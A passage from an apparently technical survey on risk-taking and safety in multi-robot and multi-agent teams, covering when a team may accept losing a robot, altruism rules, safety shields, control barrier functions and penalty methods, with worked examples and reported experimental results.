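Qu and colleagues trained agents to control heating and cooling in a simulated building, then tested them in a different climate and season. With the distance-based version, the normalised score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 for the simplest type of mixing and from 0.65 to 0.73 for the most flexible. For a third type it rose from 0.48 to 0.52, which is within the variation between training runs. In a StarCraft scenario with noisy observations, small values of ρ increased the share of battles won, but large values reduced it by making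 the agents too cautious.

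## When a team may accept the loss of a member

Teams of robots often work in places too dangerous for people, and they can sometimes finish a task after losing a member. In *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, Butler and Egerstedt (2025) therefore ask whether a robot should ever sacrifice itself for the team, or at least volunteer for the most dangerous job. Pricing risk doesn't answer this question, because it only divides among the robots a total risk that somebody has already decided to permit.

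The argument for accepting a loss has four premises:

1. The member is replaceable.
2. The team can complete its task without that member.
3. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss, including the work the member would still have done.
4. The loss harms nobody outside the team.

If all four hold, refusing the risk makes the team worse off and protects no one.

### Testing the premises

Whether a robot is replaceable depends on how soon a replacement can arrive. A warehouse can buy another robot next week, but if one of three robots searching a damaged building is lost, the other two have to finish the search. The team also loses anything that only the missing robot had, such as a thermal camera or pictures it hadn't yet sent. Simon, Richley and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment*, assume that robots transmit their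 images from each room, so the team keeps the images even if a robot never returns. In other problems they describe, a robot has to bring its goods home, so if it is lost on the way back, the team also loses what it had collected.

A team may be able to continue after one loss but not after a second. If a team of three needs two members, it can spare one robot, but taking the same risk again could end the mission. Robots that can't communicate won't detect the loss. A single event, such as a floor collapse, may also destroy several robots at once.

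The comparison of gain and loss can be written as a rule. Let G be the gain from a risky action, p the added chance of losing the robot, F the value of its future work and V the cost of replacing it, all in the same units. The risk is worth taking if

G > p(F + V).

Suppose a robot can search three rooms that no teammate can reach, but there is a 10% chance that the floor will collapse and destroy the robot on its way out. If it survives, it can search 20 more rooms, and replacing it costs as much as five rooms are worth. The expected loss is 0.1 × (20 + 5) = 2.5 rooms, which is less than the three rooms gained, so the risk is justified. If the robot could still search 40 more rooms, the expected loss would be 4.5 and it should stay out. A team should therefore leave dangerous jobs until late in a mission, when a robot has less left to do, unless the jobs are urgent.

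The last premise fails for a robot that is carrying an injured person, however cheap the robot is. It can also fail in less obvious cases, for example if a disabled robot blocks the only exit or its battery starts a fire. The whole argument also depends on members being replaceable in the way equipment is, so it does not apply to a human rescuer who works alongside the robots as part of the team.

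### Hamilton's rule with robots

Biologists have a well-known condition for when self-sacrifice can spread through a population. According to Hamilton's rule, genes for helping a relative tend to spread if

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B the benefit to the relative, and r their genetic relatedness. Butler and Egerstedt give the example of a lioness who feeds her sister's starving cub. If this saves one cub, costs her a quarter of an offspring on average and the relatedness is 0.5, then 0.5 × 1 is greater than 0.25 and the rule favours helping.

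For robots, Butler and Egerstedt measure costs and benefits as progress toward a goal and replace genetic relatedness with a ratio of importance. Unlike relatedness, this ratio can exceed 1, so a robot may put a teammate's progress ahead of its own. In their simulation, two robots had to swap places and would normally have blocked each other. They found a way past each other when they were equally important, but when one was less important, it backed up and took the longer detour.

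*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* applies the rule to hazardous exploration. Robot i has a value wᵢ, and the utility of its planned path is

uᵢ = Iᵢ − αOᵢ − wᵢHᵢ.

Iᵢ is the information the robot gains, Oᵢ is its overlap with teammates' paths, α is the penalty for overlap, and Hᵢ is the total hazard along its path. The hazard includes both known dangers and uncertainty about unexplored places. A robot can therefore help its teammates at its own risk by scouting a corridor, which lowers the estimated hazard there for everyone who follows.

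A robot should change its path if the cost to itself is less than the weighted benefit to the others:

Cᵢ < Σ (wⱼ/wᵢ)Bⱼ,

where Bⱼ is the benefit to teammate j. Suppose robot 1 has a value of 1 and robot 2 a value of 4. A detour would cost robot 1 three units of utility and give robot 2 one unit. Robot 1 multiplies that benefit by 4, and since 3 is less than 4, it takes the detour. Robot 2 multiplies any benefit to robot 1 by ¼, so for the same benefit of 1 it accepts only a cost below 0.25.

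These lopsided preferences all serve one objective. Each robot tries to increase its own utility plus the weighted utilities of its teammates:

sᵢ = uᵢ + Σ (wⱼ/wᵢ)uⱼ.

Multiplying by wᵢ gives the same sum for every robot,

W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

If robot i changes its path, the change in W is therefore wᵢ times the change in sᵢ, so any change that raises sᵢ also raises W. The detour, for instance, raises W by 1 × (−3) + 4 × 1 = 1. Game theorists call this a weighted potential game. The robots take turns choosing the best path given everyone else's announced plans. W can't fall at any turn, so they can't keep undoing each other's improvements.

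The robots may still stop at a poor joint plan. As with the two weather gambles, changing one robot's path at a time can fail to improve a plan even when changing several at once would help. The proof that the robots reach the best joint plan assumes that W is strictly concave in all the paths together, which rules out separate peaks. The bell-shaped hazards in the experiments break this assumption, because a robot may do well by passing a hazard on the left or on the right, while every path in between is worse. The software also searches for each robot's best path only approximately. The proof therefore shows why the method is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the robots find the best plan in the tests.

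This work is planning and game theory rather than reinforcement learning, because the robots compute their paths from a given model of hazards and information and don't learn a policy from rewards.

### Counting value twice

Value enters this method in two places. It multiplies hazard in each robot's utility, and then it multiplies the whole utility in the common objective. Written out, the objective is

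W = Σ wᵢ(Iᵢ − αOᵢ) − Σ wᵢ²Hᵢ,

so hazard counts in proportion to the square of value. A robot worth four times as much as another gets sixteen times the protection.

That can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one of the two robots must pass a burning doorway to open it from the other side, and neither would learn anything on the way. Robot 2 is sturdier, so its hazard is 2%, compared with 20% for robot 1. Sending robot 2 puts 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 units of value at risk, and sending robot 1 puts 0.20 at risk, so robot 2 should go. The common objective instead gives a penalty of 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 for robot 2 and 0.20 for robot 1, so a team following it would send robot 1.

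A discovery by robot 2 also counts four times as much as the same discovery by robot 1, although the team learns the same thing either way. Giving every teammate's utility a weight of 1 would fix both problems, because the objective would then be total information minus overlap minus the expected loss of value. The paper describes such weights as one possible case, but its experiments compare only value ratios with complete selfishness. Designers who want extra protection for valuable robots can keep the square, but they should do so deliberately.

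### What the exploration tests measured

In the simulations, four robots explored a 3-by-2-unit rectangle with two known hazards, planning four steps at a time. In the main example, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. The low-value robots multiplied benefits to the high-value robots by about 2.7, while the high-value robots multiplied benefits to the low-value ones by 0.375. The common objective counted hazard to a high-value robot about seven times as much as hazard to a low-value one.

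The tests covered five combinations of values and risk tolerances, with 50 trials each. Altruistic and selfish robots reduced uncertainty about the map by similar amounts. The altruistic robots generally kept farther apart, which was the most consistent difference. When the team had valuable members, altruism also lowered value-weighted risk, and the less valuable robots did more of the exploring near hazards.

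The 50 trials differed only in the initial guesses for the paths, so they show that the planner is stable on one map but not how it would do on others. The simulator also never removed a robot. It added up hazard as a score, which can't be a probability of loss because it is at least 1 per step at the centre of a hazard. The test therefore can't show whether the team would have finished after a real loss, or how much future work it would have missed.

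The planner also ran on small wheeled robots in an indoor arena, with a separate safety controller to prevent collisions. The robots followed the planned paths, reduced uncertainty and kept their distance. The experiment shows that the plans are practical to execute in real time, but it doesn't test the case for sacrificing a robot.

Fixed values also don't reflect how much danger a robot is already in. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calculates a robot's importance by dividing its fixed priority by its current safety margin. If two robots have equal priority and margins of 0.1 and 0.5 metres, the robot with the larger margin gives the other's safety five times the weight of its own. In a two-robot simulation with priorities of 1 and 1,000, the higher-priority robot had a wider choice of safe actions, and both robots stayed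 safe. The helper gave up only some of its safety margin, so this form of altruism doesn't require a team to accept the loss of a robot.

### A minimum for each robot, or a choice for the commander

An older approach sets a minimum chance of survival for every robot. *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) considers robots that deliver aid in a war zone, where the planner knows the probability that a robot survives each road. The planner maximises the expected number of sites that at least one robot reaches, while giving every robot at least a stated probability of getting to its final destination.

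In one example, two robots start from one of five sites, and each must return with a probability of at least 0.75. The best route for a single robot reaches 3.88 sites on average, counting the start, and the robot returns with a probability of 0.794. A second robot raises the average to 4.905. Both routes include the same far site, which each robot reaches with probability 0.96, so at least one gets there with probability 1 − 0.04² = 0.9984. Duplicate visits make the mission less dependent on any one robot, though they can look wasteful if every robot survives.

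The planner chooses routes one robot at a time, each time adding the route that gains the most. This works because each additional robot adds less than it would have added to a smaller team. If the planner could find the best route for each robot exactly, the result would be at least 1 − e^(−p) of the best possible, where p is the required survival probability, or 53% for p = 0.75 and 61% for p = 0.95. In simulations, the method came much closer to the best plan than this guarantee, and it handled 900 sites and 25 robots.

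This minimum applies to each robot separately, so it stops the planner from treating one robot as expendable, but the number of losses it permits grows with the team. In the small example, the second robot's route ends on the same roads as the first's, so both have the same chance of returning, and the chance of losing at least one is 37%. A team of 25 robots, each with a 0.75 chance of returning, the minimum allowed, would lose 6.25 robots on average.

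Simon and colleagues drop the individual minimum and explicitly accept that one robot may bear much more risk than another. Their planner looks for plans where any increase in expected reward would lower the expected number of survivors. A person then picks a plan from the resulting trade-off curve.

Their test case sends three robots into a model of the San Diego Museum of Art to photograph 23 galleries, with a 20% chance of losing a robot each time it uses the stairs. The search found 167 plans in about five minutes. In one of the more cautious plans, a single robot enters and visits the most rewarding galleries in a fairly safe part of the ground floor. In one of the riskier plans, all three enter and cover many of the same rooms, so the team still gets its pictures if it loses a robot early. Even in that plan, the robots skip a risky corner that offers little reward.

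A commander can use the curve without naming the value of a robot in advance, but every choice implies one. Suppose one plan has an expected reward of 6 and 2.8 expected survivors, and the next has an expected reward of 8 and 2.3 expected survivors. Choosing the second gives up half a robot on average for two more units of reward, which makes sense only if a robot is worth less than four units. The commander may well find it easier to judge this with the options in view than to state a value beforehand.

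As with Plans A and B, expected losses don't determine the chance of mission failure, so a commander whose mission needs two robots should also ask for the chance of failure. Both this method and the one with individual minimums assume that robots are lost independently. If the robots share a hazard, redundant visits are less reliable than these methods predict.

### The case for keeping every robot

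In *DORA*, Vielfaure, Arseneault and colleagues (2021) argue that caution and exploration conflict only in the short term. A failed robot gathers no more information, and if nobody replaces it, the team explores more slowly from then on. Avoiding danger can therefore increase what the team learns overall, even if it leaves some places unvisited.

The robots share a map of measured radiation and of when a robot last visited each place. At each step, a robot combines the direction in which radiation decreases with the direction of the least recently visited places, giving safety twice the weight. This method was compared with frontier exploration, which heads for the edge of the explored area and ignores risk, and with random movement.

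The simulations used 10, 15 or 20 robots in a 20-by-20-metre area with two radiation sources, and ran for 300 steps. Across 50 runs of each method, frontier exploration covered slightly more ground than DORA but rarely left any robots working. In one run with 20 robots, 18 were still working at the end under DORA, 7 under random movement and none under frontier exploration.

The result was different in a test with three physical robots in a 2-by-2-metre arena with one emulated radiation source. Frontier exploration lost all three robots in each of five runs and covered considerably less ground than DORA. No robot could get far from the source in such a small arena, so the frontier exploration team probably lost all its robots before it could finish exploring.

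Whether the losses in these simulations are acceptable depends on the value of future work. Losing every robot for slightly better coverage is a good trade if the mission ends at step 300 and robots cost nothing, but a bad one if there is another building to search afterwards. The losses also didn't give the team access to the dangerous places. In the run with 20 robots, both methods left roughly the same areas unexplored, because DORA avoided them and the frontier robots failed as they approached.

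DORA is strong evidence against ignoring risk but weaker evidence against accepting it deliberately, since the frontier robots never checked whether a dangerous step was worth taking. A planner that risked one robot for a valuable discovery and kept the rest away would have been a stronger baseline. Vielfaure and colleagues themselves suggest that robots could take more risks as a rescue becomes more urgent.

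### When the safe plan will probably fail

Urgency affects how much risk a team should accept because some tasks have a threshold. For example, half the water needed to put out a fire may achieve nothing. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar, 2021) borrows an idea from research on foraging animals, which prefer a steady food supply when it meets their needs and gamble on a variable one when it doesn't.

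Suppose a fire needs 10 units of water, and two possible groups of robots would bring the same average amount with different reliability. If the amounts are normally distributed, the chances of success are:

| Average amount | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 1 | 84% |
| 11 | 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 1 | 16% |
| 9 | 3 | 37% |

The reliable group is better when the average is above the requirement, but the unreliable group has more than twice the chance of success when the average is below it. Rudolph and colleagues maximise the probability of success directly, so their method switches between caution and risk without a separate setting. When there are several tasks, it maximises the chance of success on the one most likely to fail.

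Rudolph and colleagues' method generally outperformed risk-neutral, risk-averse and random allocation on 100 generated problems. It also completed both tasks far more often in 10,000 simulated emergencies, in which 15 robots had to fight a fire and clear debris. But the second test provides little evidence about the value of taking risks. The tasks required 11 and 14 units of capability, and the method's allocation supplied 13 and 16 on average, so the team was never so short of capability that it needed to gamble. The risk-averse allocation supplied exactly 11 and 14, because that method was not rewarded for exceeding the requirements. Its lack of a safety margin probably explains much of the difference in results.

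In this work, the uncertainty is about what robots can carry rather than whether they survive, but the same logic applies to taking a dangerous shortcut when the safe route would get the team there too late. The logic needs a limit, because a planner that maximizes only the chance of success would sacrifice the entire team to raise that chance from 1% to 2%. The gain still has to exceed the loss, even in a desperate situation, where the safe alternative is more likely to be worth very little.

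### Teams that learn to take risks

Reinforcement learning can produce sacrifice without an explicit rule. In *Learning Coordinated Maneuver in Adversarial Environments*, Hu, Limbu and colleagues (2024) trained a central controller for robots crossing danger zones. A robot can slow down to guard the others, for example by holding back flames in a corridor. A stationary guard cuts the risk from one source by 60% for every robot in the zone, including the guard, and two stationary guards cut it by 84%. The team receives a penalty for all accumulated risk and for every robot's travel time.

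A lone robot facing one source should always cross at full speed, because guarding keeps it in danger for longer. Robots in teams learned to take turns, with one guarding from the edge of the zone, where the risk was lowest, while another crossed. In the hardest environment, with three overlapping sources, one robot stopped in the middle of the danger zone. This raised its own risk but protected two teammates in greater danger, who later guarded it as it left. The team's average cost in that environment was 26.87, compared with 44.70 when each robot acted greedily on its own.

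The controller learned to move risk from one robot to another, but it couldn't learn the effects of losing a robot, because risk was only a penalty and never made a robot stop working. There was also no limit on how much of the risk a single robot could bear.

Training with permanent losses would let the team's reward reflect the lost work, but discounting can make that work count for too little. With γ = 0.9 and one room searched per step, 40 future rooms count as fewer than 10. The expected loss from crossing the weak floor would then be less than 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5 rooms instead of 4.5, and the robot would take a risk that its designers should reject. Episodes that end too early have the same effect, since work after the end is not counted.

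Recent work examines similar choices in teams of language models that communicate in words. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents that run out of energy become inactive, and teammates can donate energy to reactivate them. Under a shared objective, some agents gave away so much that they became inactive themselves. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train teams of up to nine agents on a single collective reward. Cooperation did not improve uniformly and depended on incentives and enforcement, so a shared reward alone may not make agents reliably willing to make sacrifices for each other.

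Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let untrained groups of five language-model agents vote on laws for a shared fishery. In the harshest version, the lake could sustain a catch of 28 units per round and each agent needed 7, so there was enough for only four agents. The agents often proposed removing a member and then voted the proposal down. In a controlled comparison, the same removal law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% of the time when the removal was set for a later crisis. Adding one sentence to the instructions could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

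If wording has that much influence, designers shouldn't leave the decision to a vote among agents. They can state the value of each member and the acceptable losses beforehand, so that other people can check them. They can also reduce the need for sacrifice. When Rehm gave the group a reserve of 100 units, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in ten of those eleven runs all five agents were still there at the end.

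## Forbidding unsafe actions

Once designers have decided which losses they will accept, they still need to keep the robots within those limits. A multiplier penalises unsafe behaviour during training, but the trained policy can still choose an unsafe action. A *shield* checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Most shields are designed to prevent all violations, including during training, when the policy is still poor.

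### Checking joint actions

The safety of a robot's next move often depends on what its teammates do at the same moment, so a shield for a team has to check the joint action. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The model only has to cover what matters for the rule. For a rule against collisions, the distance between the robots may be enough. The robots learn everything else by trial and error.

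The method treats safety as a game in which the environment produces an observation and the shield responds with a joint action. An algorithm finds all the situations from which the shield can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield lets a joint action through if it leads to one of these situations. Otherwise it substitutes a joint action that does, changing as few robots' actions as possible. If two robots stand next to each other in a single-lane corridor, and the one on the right tries to move left while the other stays, the shield makes both stay. It also gives the robot on the right a small penalty so that it can learn from the correction.

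A single central shield quickly becomes too large as robots are added. With five actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions and four robots have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build central shields for more than two agents on their grid maps. Their alternative, *factored shielding*, gives each 3-by-3 block of the map its own shield, which checks only the robots in that block. A robot can cross into another block only if both blocks' shields allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Each shield must therefore account for the possibility that a departing robot will be blocked, which can cause delays at the borders.

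On four maps with two agents each, the unshielded method averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation. Both kinds of shield reduced this to zero, with the following average rewards:

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The central shield raised the reward on three maps, so forbidding unsafe actions doesn't always reduce performance. It can also keep agents from exploring actions that would only have disrupted their learning. Larger collision penalties were a poor substitute for the shield. With these penalties, agents that learned independently still collided on some maps, and on two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

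Factored shields also worked in two tasks with four agents. In the harder task, unshielded agents collided 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never collided. However, the unshielded agents earned more reward in that task.

### Shields that rely on obligations

Factored shields still have to exchange information about robots that cross borders. If each robot has its own shield and can't communicate, the shields may have to forbid far more than necessary. Suppose two robots stand at a doorway and each can wait or enter. The only unsafe combination is for both to enter. A central shield can allow the other three combinations, but a robot's own shield has no information about the other robot's next action. If each shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots wait forever.

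*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) avoids this by assigning obligations to each robot. If robot 2 has to wait, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter. Obligations may depend on each other in a circle, which could make the safety argument circular, so an algorithm checks the whole set, called a contract, at once. The obligations must imply the team's safety rule and be possible to keep. Each robot must always have a list of permitted actions such that every combination of actions from the lists keeps all the obligations and leads to a state where suitable lists exist again.

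A team that follows a certified contract never breaks the safety rule, and its robots don't need to communicate while acting. This guarantee requires a finite model that exactly represents everything relevant to safety, whereas ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a rough model. Each robot must also be able to work out its own list from what it observes.

Safe contracts may lead to different rewards, so the method certifies a library of them before training, tries them for blocks of episodes, and increasingly uses those with the best recent rewards. It switches contracts only between episodes, which preserves the guarantee. A second theorem states that the best safe return remains achievable if some contract in the library permits the best safe policy. The theorem doesn't ensure that the search finds such a contract or that the agents learn the policy.

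In three of the six tasks tested, separate shields without obligations could not enforce the chosen safety rule. In one of these, two robots stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without obligations, the runner's shield must account for a teammate stepping off a plate, so a cautious version keeps the runner out of the doorways. With a contract that keeps the other two on their plates, the runner can cross. In the other three tasks, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and nearly as much as a shielded central controller.

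No task had more than three learning agents, yet some tasks already required an extensive search. For a line of cars with two learning followers, the search examined 12,001 possible contracts and certified 22. The results show that obligations can recover much of what separate shields lose, but they provide little evidence about larger teams.

### Barrier functions and conflicting rules

These shields need a finite list of states, whereas a drone's position and speed vary continuously. Engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a number B that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, together with a rule about how fast it may fall:

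dB/dt ≥ −kB,

where k is a positive constant. Far from the edge, B is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the edge, B is zero and may not fall any further. The state therefore stays inside the set as long as some available action obeys the rule.

For example, if a robot can change its speed instantly and must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, B can be its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5. With k = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. If the robot needs time to brake, B has to include the braking distance.

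*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) computes B for a pair of robots as the smallest distance they would reach if both did their best to avoid each other, minus the required distance. If the learned policies propose actions that break the rule, a filter substitutes the closest pair of actions that obeys it. This guarantees safety for two robots, but the pairwise rules can conflict when there are three.

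Suppose three robots are in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. Their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart, and each robot can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. The middle robot is standing still. The other two are each 2.75 metres away from it and driving toward it at 2 metres per second.

Each pair is safe when considered alone. The left and middle robots stay at least 1.75 metres apart if the left one brakes and the middle one moves right, and the right and middle robots do the same if the right one brakes and the middle one moves left. The outer robots each need 2 metres to stop, which would leave them 1.5 metres apart. But the middle robot is between them and needs 1 metre on each side, so at least one pair will come too close whatever the robots do.

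If the outer robots brake as hard as they can, after one second each is 1.25 metres from the middle robot and still moving at 1 metre per second. The rule for the left pair now requires the middle robot to accelerate right at full power, while the rule for the right pair requires it to accelerate left, so no action satisfies both.

Engineers call such a region a "leaky corner". Finding these regions exactly would require analysing all the robots together, which quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. Choi and colleagues therefore train the robots to avoid situations where several rules apply at once. They calculate a *conflict range*, the distance beyond which a robot can avoid a collision even if the other robot behaves in the worst possible way. If only one neighbour is within this range, the two can cooperate while the others keep clear.

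During training, a robot receives a penalty when at least two neighbours are within its conflict range and approaching, but not when only one is. In the corridor, this would encourage one of the outer robots to hold back until the other two had resolved their conflict. If several robots get close anyway, the filter enforces the rule for the most urgent pair. The method doesn't guarantee safety for groups of three or more, because a robot's neighbours may still get in each other's way.

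In simulation, Choi and colleagues trained policies with four drones and tested them with eight. The drones never came too close to each other, whereas under each of two earlier methods they were too close about 9% of the time. In a real flight, three drones using a policy trained with the filter finished their course in 13 seconds. With a policy trained without it, they took 25 seconds, because the filter, which was active during the flight, kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and that drone had to go around again.

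Air taxis were a harder test because they can't stop in the air. The table compares the full method with two simpler forms of training. A near-collision means two vehicles were closer than the required distance.

| Training | Near-collisions, 8 taxis merging | Travel time | Near-collisions, 16 taxis crossing | Travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 0.055% | 676 s | 0.058% | 987 s |
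| Filter only | 0.042% | 618 s | 0.129% | 781 s |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 0.021% | 451 s | 0.056% | 661 s |

The full method was fastest in both tests, but its safety advantage almost disappeared at the crossing. Training with the filter alone more than doubled near-collisions there, perhaps because the filter did not keep a third vehicle away from a pair already manoeuvring.

Rules of this kind can also make robots so cautious that they block each other. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, a learned policy therefore chooses a nearby target for each robot every few steps, and a separate controller steers the robot toward it using only movements that respect its distance rules. Training is faster because the controller does not solve an optimisation problem at every step. Policies trained with three robots worked with up to 21. Their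 safety rates were only nearly perfect, so the assumptions behind the method's guarantee presumably did not always hold.

### What bans cost

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) gives an early example of how a shield can reduce performance. Its shield simulates what would happen if the robots took the proposed step and then braked until they stopped. If no robot would hit anything, the step is safe, because the team can always stop afterwards. If one robot is at risk, a simple version makes the entire team brake. MAMPS stops only the robots at risk and then checks again, because a robot that brakes may be in the way of the one behind it.

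With an accurate model and no randomness, this guarantees that a team starting at rest and clear of obstacles never collides with anything. In simulation, shielded robots were always safe, whereas with four robots and four obstacles, an unshielded robot stayed safe for a whole episode less than half the time. Teams of three with MAMPS reached their goals almost as often as unshielded teams, but teams of four did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more encounters between robots led to more braking. The comparison somewhat favors the unshielded robots, because they could collide and still count as having reached their goals. Stopping the whole team was far worse, often by a factor of ten.

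Bans also restrict exploration. A robot that may never go near its teammates can't find out how to pass them efficiently. Choi and colleagues leave the filter off for the first half of training, then switch it on and gradually increase the required distance. This produced less cautious policies that performed better, but the method is suitable only for simulators because it gives up safety during early training.

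Shielding can also leave an agent unsafe once the shield is removed. An unshielded agent learns to avoid a dangerous action because the action leads to a bad reward, but if a shield always blocks the action, the agent never receives that reward. Suppose a robot has learned to value a safe detour at −2 because it takes time, while a blocked shortcut across a weak floor still has its initial value of 0. Without the shield, the robot will take the shortcut because it has the higher value.

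Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shielding with a two-player version of the computer game Snake in which one player was a learning agent. The shield calculated the risk of each action over the next few steps and blocked those that were too dangerous. Shielded agents always performed better during training. But when the shield was removed after training, their final policies were less safe in most experiments than those of agents trained without one. This happened even when agents were penalized for blocked actions, so penalties may not be enough to teach a team to be safe on its own.

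Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training. In a team with contract-based shields, losing one shield would also endanger the other robots. If robot 2's shield fails at the doorway and robot 2 enters, robot 1's shield will still let robot 1 enter, because that shield relies on robot 2's obligation to wait.

### Shields that allow some risk

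When every route carries some risk, a shield that allows only actions with no risk of a violation may block nearly everything. Blocking only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold leaves more routes open, but it doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with each risky action. Suppose a robot may have at most a 5% chance of being lost during a search, and two weak floors each carry a 4% risk. Each crossing is below a 5% threshold, but a robot that sets out to cross both has a 1 − 0.96² = 7.8% chance of being lost. Whether the second crossing is acceptable therefore depends on whether the robot has already made the first.

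In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems for which no shield is both *safe*, meaning that it keeps every policy within the limit, and *maximally permissive*, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is already within the limit. This is true even of shields that keep a running total of the risk taken so far.

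A small example is enough for the proof. A robot enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that destroys the robot, and the robot's chance of being destroyed must not exceed 50%.

| Exit chosen in room 1 | Exit chosen in room 2 | Chance of destruction | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safe | safe | 0% | yes |
| deadly | safe | 50% | yes |
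| safe | deadly | 50% | yes |
| deadly | deadly | 100% | no |

Suppose the robot is in room 1 and heads for the deadly exit. Blocking this move interferes with the acceptable policy that uses the deadly exit only in room 1. If the shield allows the move, it must block the deadly exit in room 2 to stay safe, which interferes with the acceptable policy that uses the deadly exit only there. The right decision depends on what the robot would have done in the other room, which the shield never observes. With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears because the shield can block both deadly exits without affecting any acceptable policy.

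Heck and colleagues therefore settle for *saturated* shields, which are safe and can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one such shield allows the deadly exit only in room 1, and another allows it only in room 2. To approximate such a shield, they start with one that permits only the safest actions and add choices from records of the agent's behaviour, as long as the worst policy the shield permits stays within the limit. They can also add choices while the agent is operating, but only between runs. If the shield changed during a run, it could allow the deadly exit in whichever room came up, and the robot would always be destroyed.

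In one test, a simulated delivery drone had to keep its chance of a crash below 20%:

| Shield | Actions allowed | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the safest actions | 21% | 0% |
| Threshold for each action | 100% | 24% |
| Built from earlier records | 66% | 20% |
| Built during operation | 54% | 16% |

The threshold shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. The two new shields met the limit while allowing far more actions than the strictest shield. This advantage depends on the agent, because when the drone chose its actions at random, the new shields allowed no more than the strictest one.

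Heck and colleagues study a single agent, so applying their results to a team acting simultaneously is an inference. Risks clearly still add up, since two robots that each cross one of the weak floors at the same moment would exceed a 5% team limit, even though each crossing alone is within the threshold. A central shield could avoid this by checking the joint action. It would still face the impossibility result, because one can treat a centrally controlled team as a single agent whose actions are joint actions.

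With separate shields, the problem of the two rooms can also arise between the two robots. Robot 1's shield has no information about what robot 2 is about to do. If it blocks robot 1 from crossing, it interferes with an acceptable joint policy in which only robot 1 crosses. If it allows the crossing, robot 2's shield has to block robot 2. The doorway creates the same conflict with a limit of zero, so separate shields cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive, even where a single agent's shield could be.

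Designers can divide the team's risk limit between the robots beforehand, as they would for a joint chance constraint. But if one robot gets 4% and the other gets 1%, only the first could ever cross.

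## Discouraging risky actions without forbidding them

A shield that blocks every risky action also blocks the ones worth taking. Designers can instead leave risky actions available but make them less attractive or less frequent. The four main methods for doing this offer very different guarantees.

| Device | Effect on a risky action | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | Costs points if harm results | None about the level of risk |
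| Multiplier tied to a limit | Costs more while the team is over its limit | The long-run average meets the limit, under strong assumptions |
| Soft constraint | Breaks a rule at a price | Same action as a strict rule whenever the rule can be obeyed |
| Soft shield | Becomes less probable | At least as safe as the same policy without the shield, by the shield's own estimates |

### What a fixed penalty permits

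Suppose an action gains G points, causes harm with probability p, and costs a penalty F if the harm occurs. An agent that maximises its expected score is deterred only if

pF > G.

With a penalty of 100, a robot will accept a risk of up to 1% for a gain of 1 point and up to 20% for a gain of 20 points, though nobody specified either limit. If the designers later double the reward for finding a survivor, the risk the robot will accept for it also doubles, even though the safety penalty hasn't changed.

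The penalty also does not limit the total risk. If ten robots each face a different floor, and crossing it carries a 4% risk and a gain of 5 points, all ten will cross, and the chance of losing at least one is 34%.

This is the right behaviour if losing a robot really is as bad as losing 100 points, because the robots are then weighing gain against loss in the same way that justifies accepting the loss of a member. A fixed penalty suits harm whose severity is known, but if the designers have to keep losses within a stated limit, they must guess how large the penalty should be.

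Guesses at a penalty weight are hard to improve with experience. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight has no meaning of its own, since it depends on the units of the reward and of every other penalty, and that a weight that works for one task may fail on another. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, while a multiplier reached it with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

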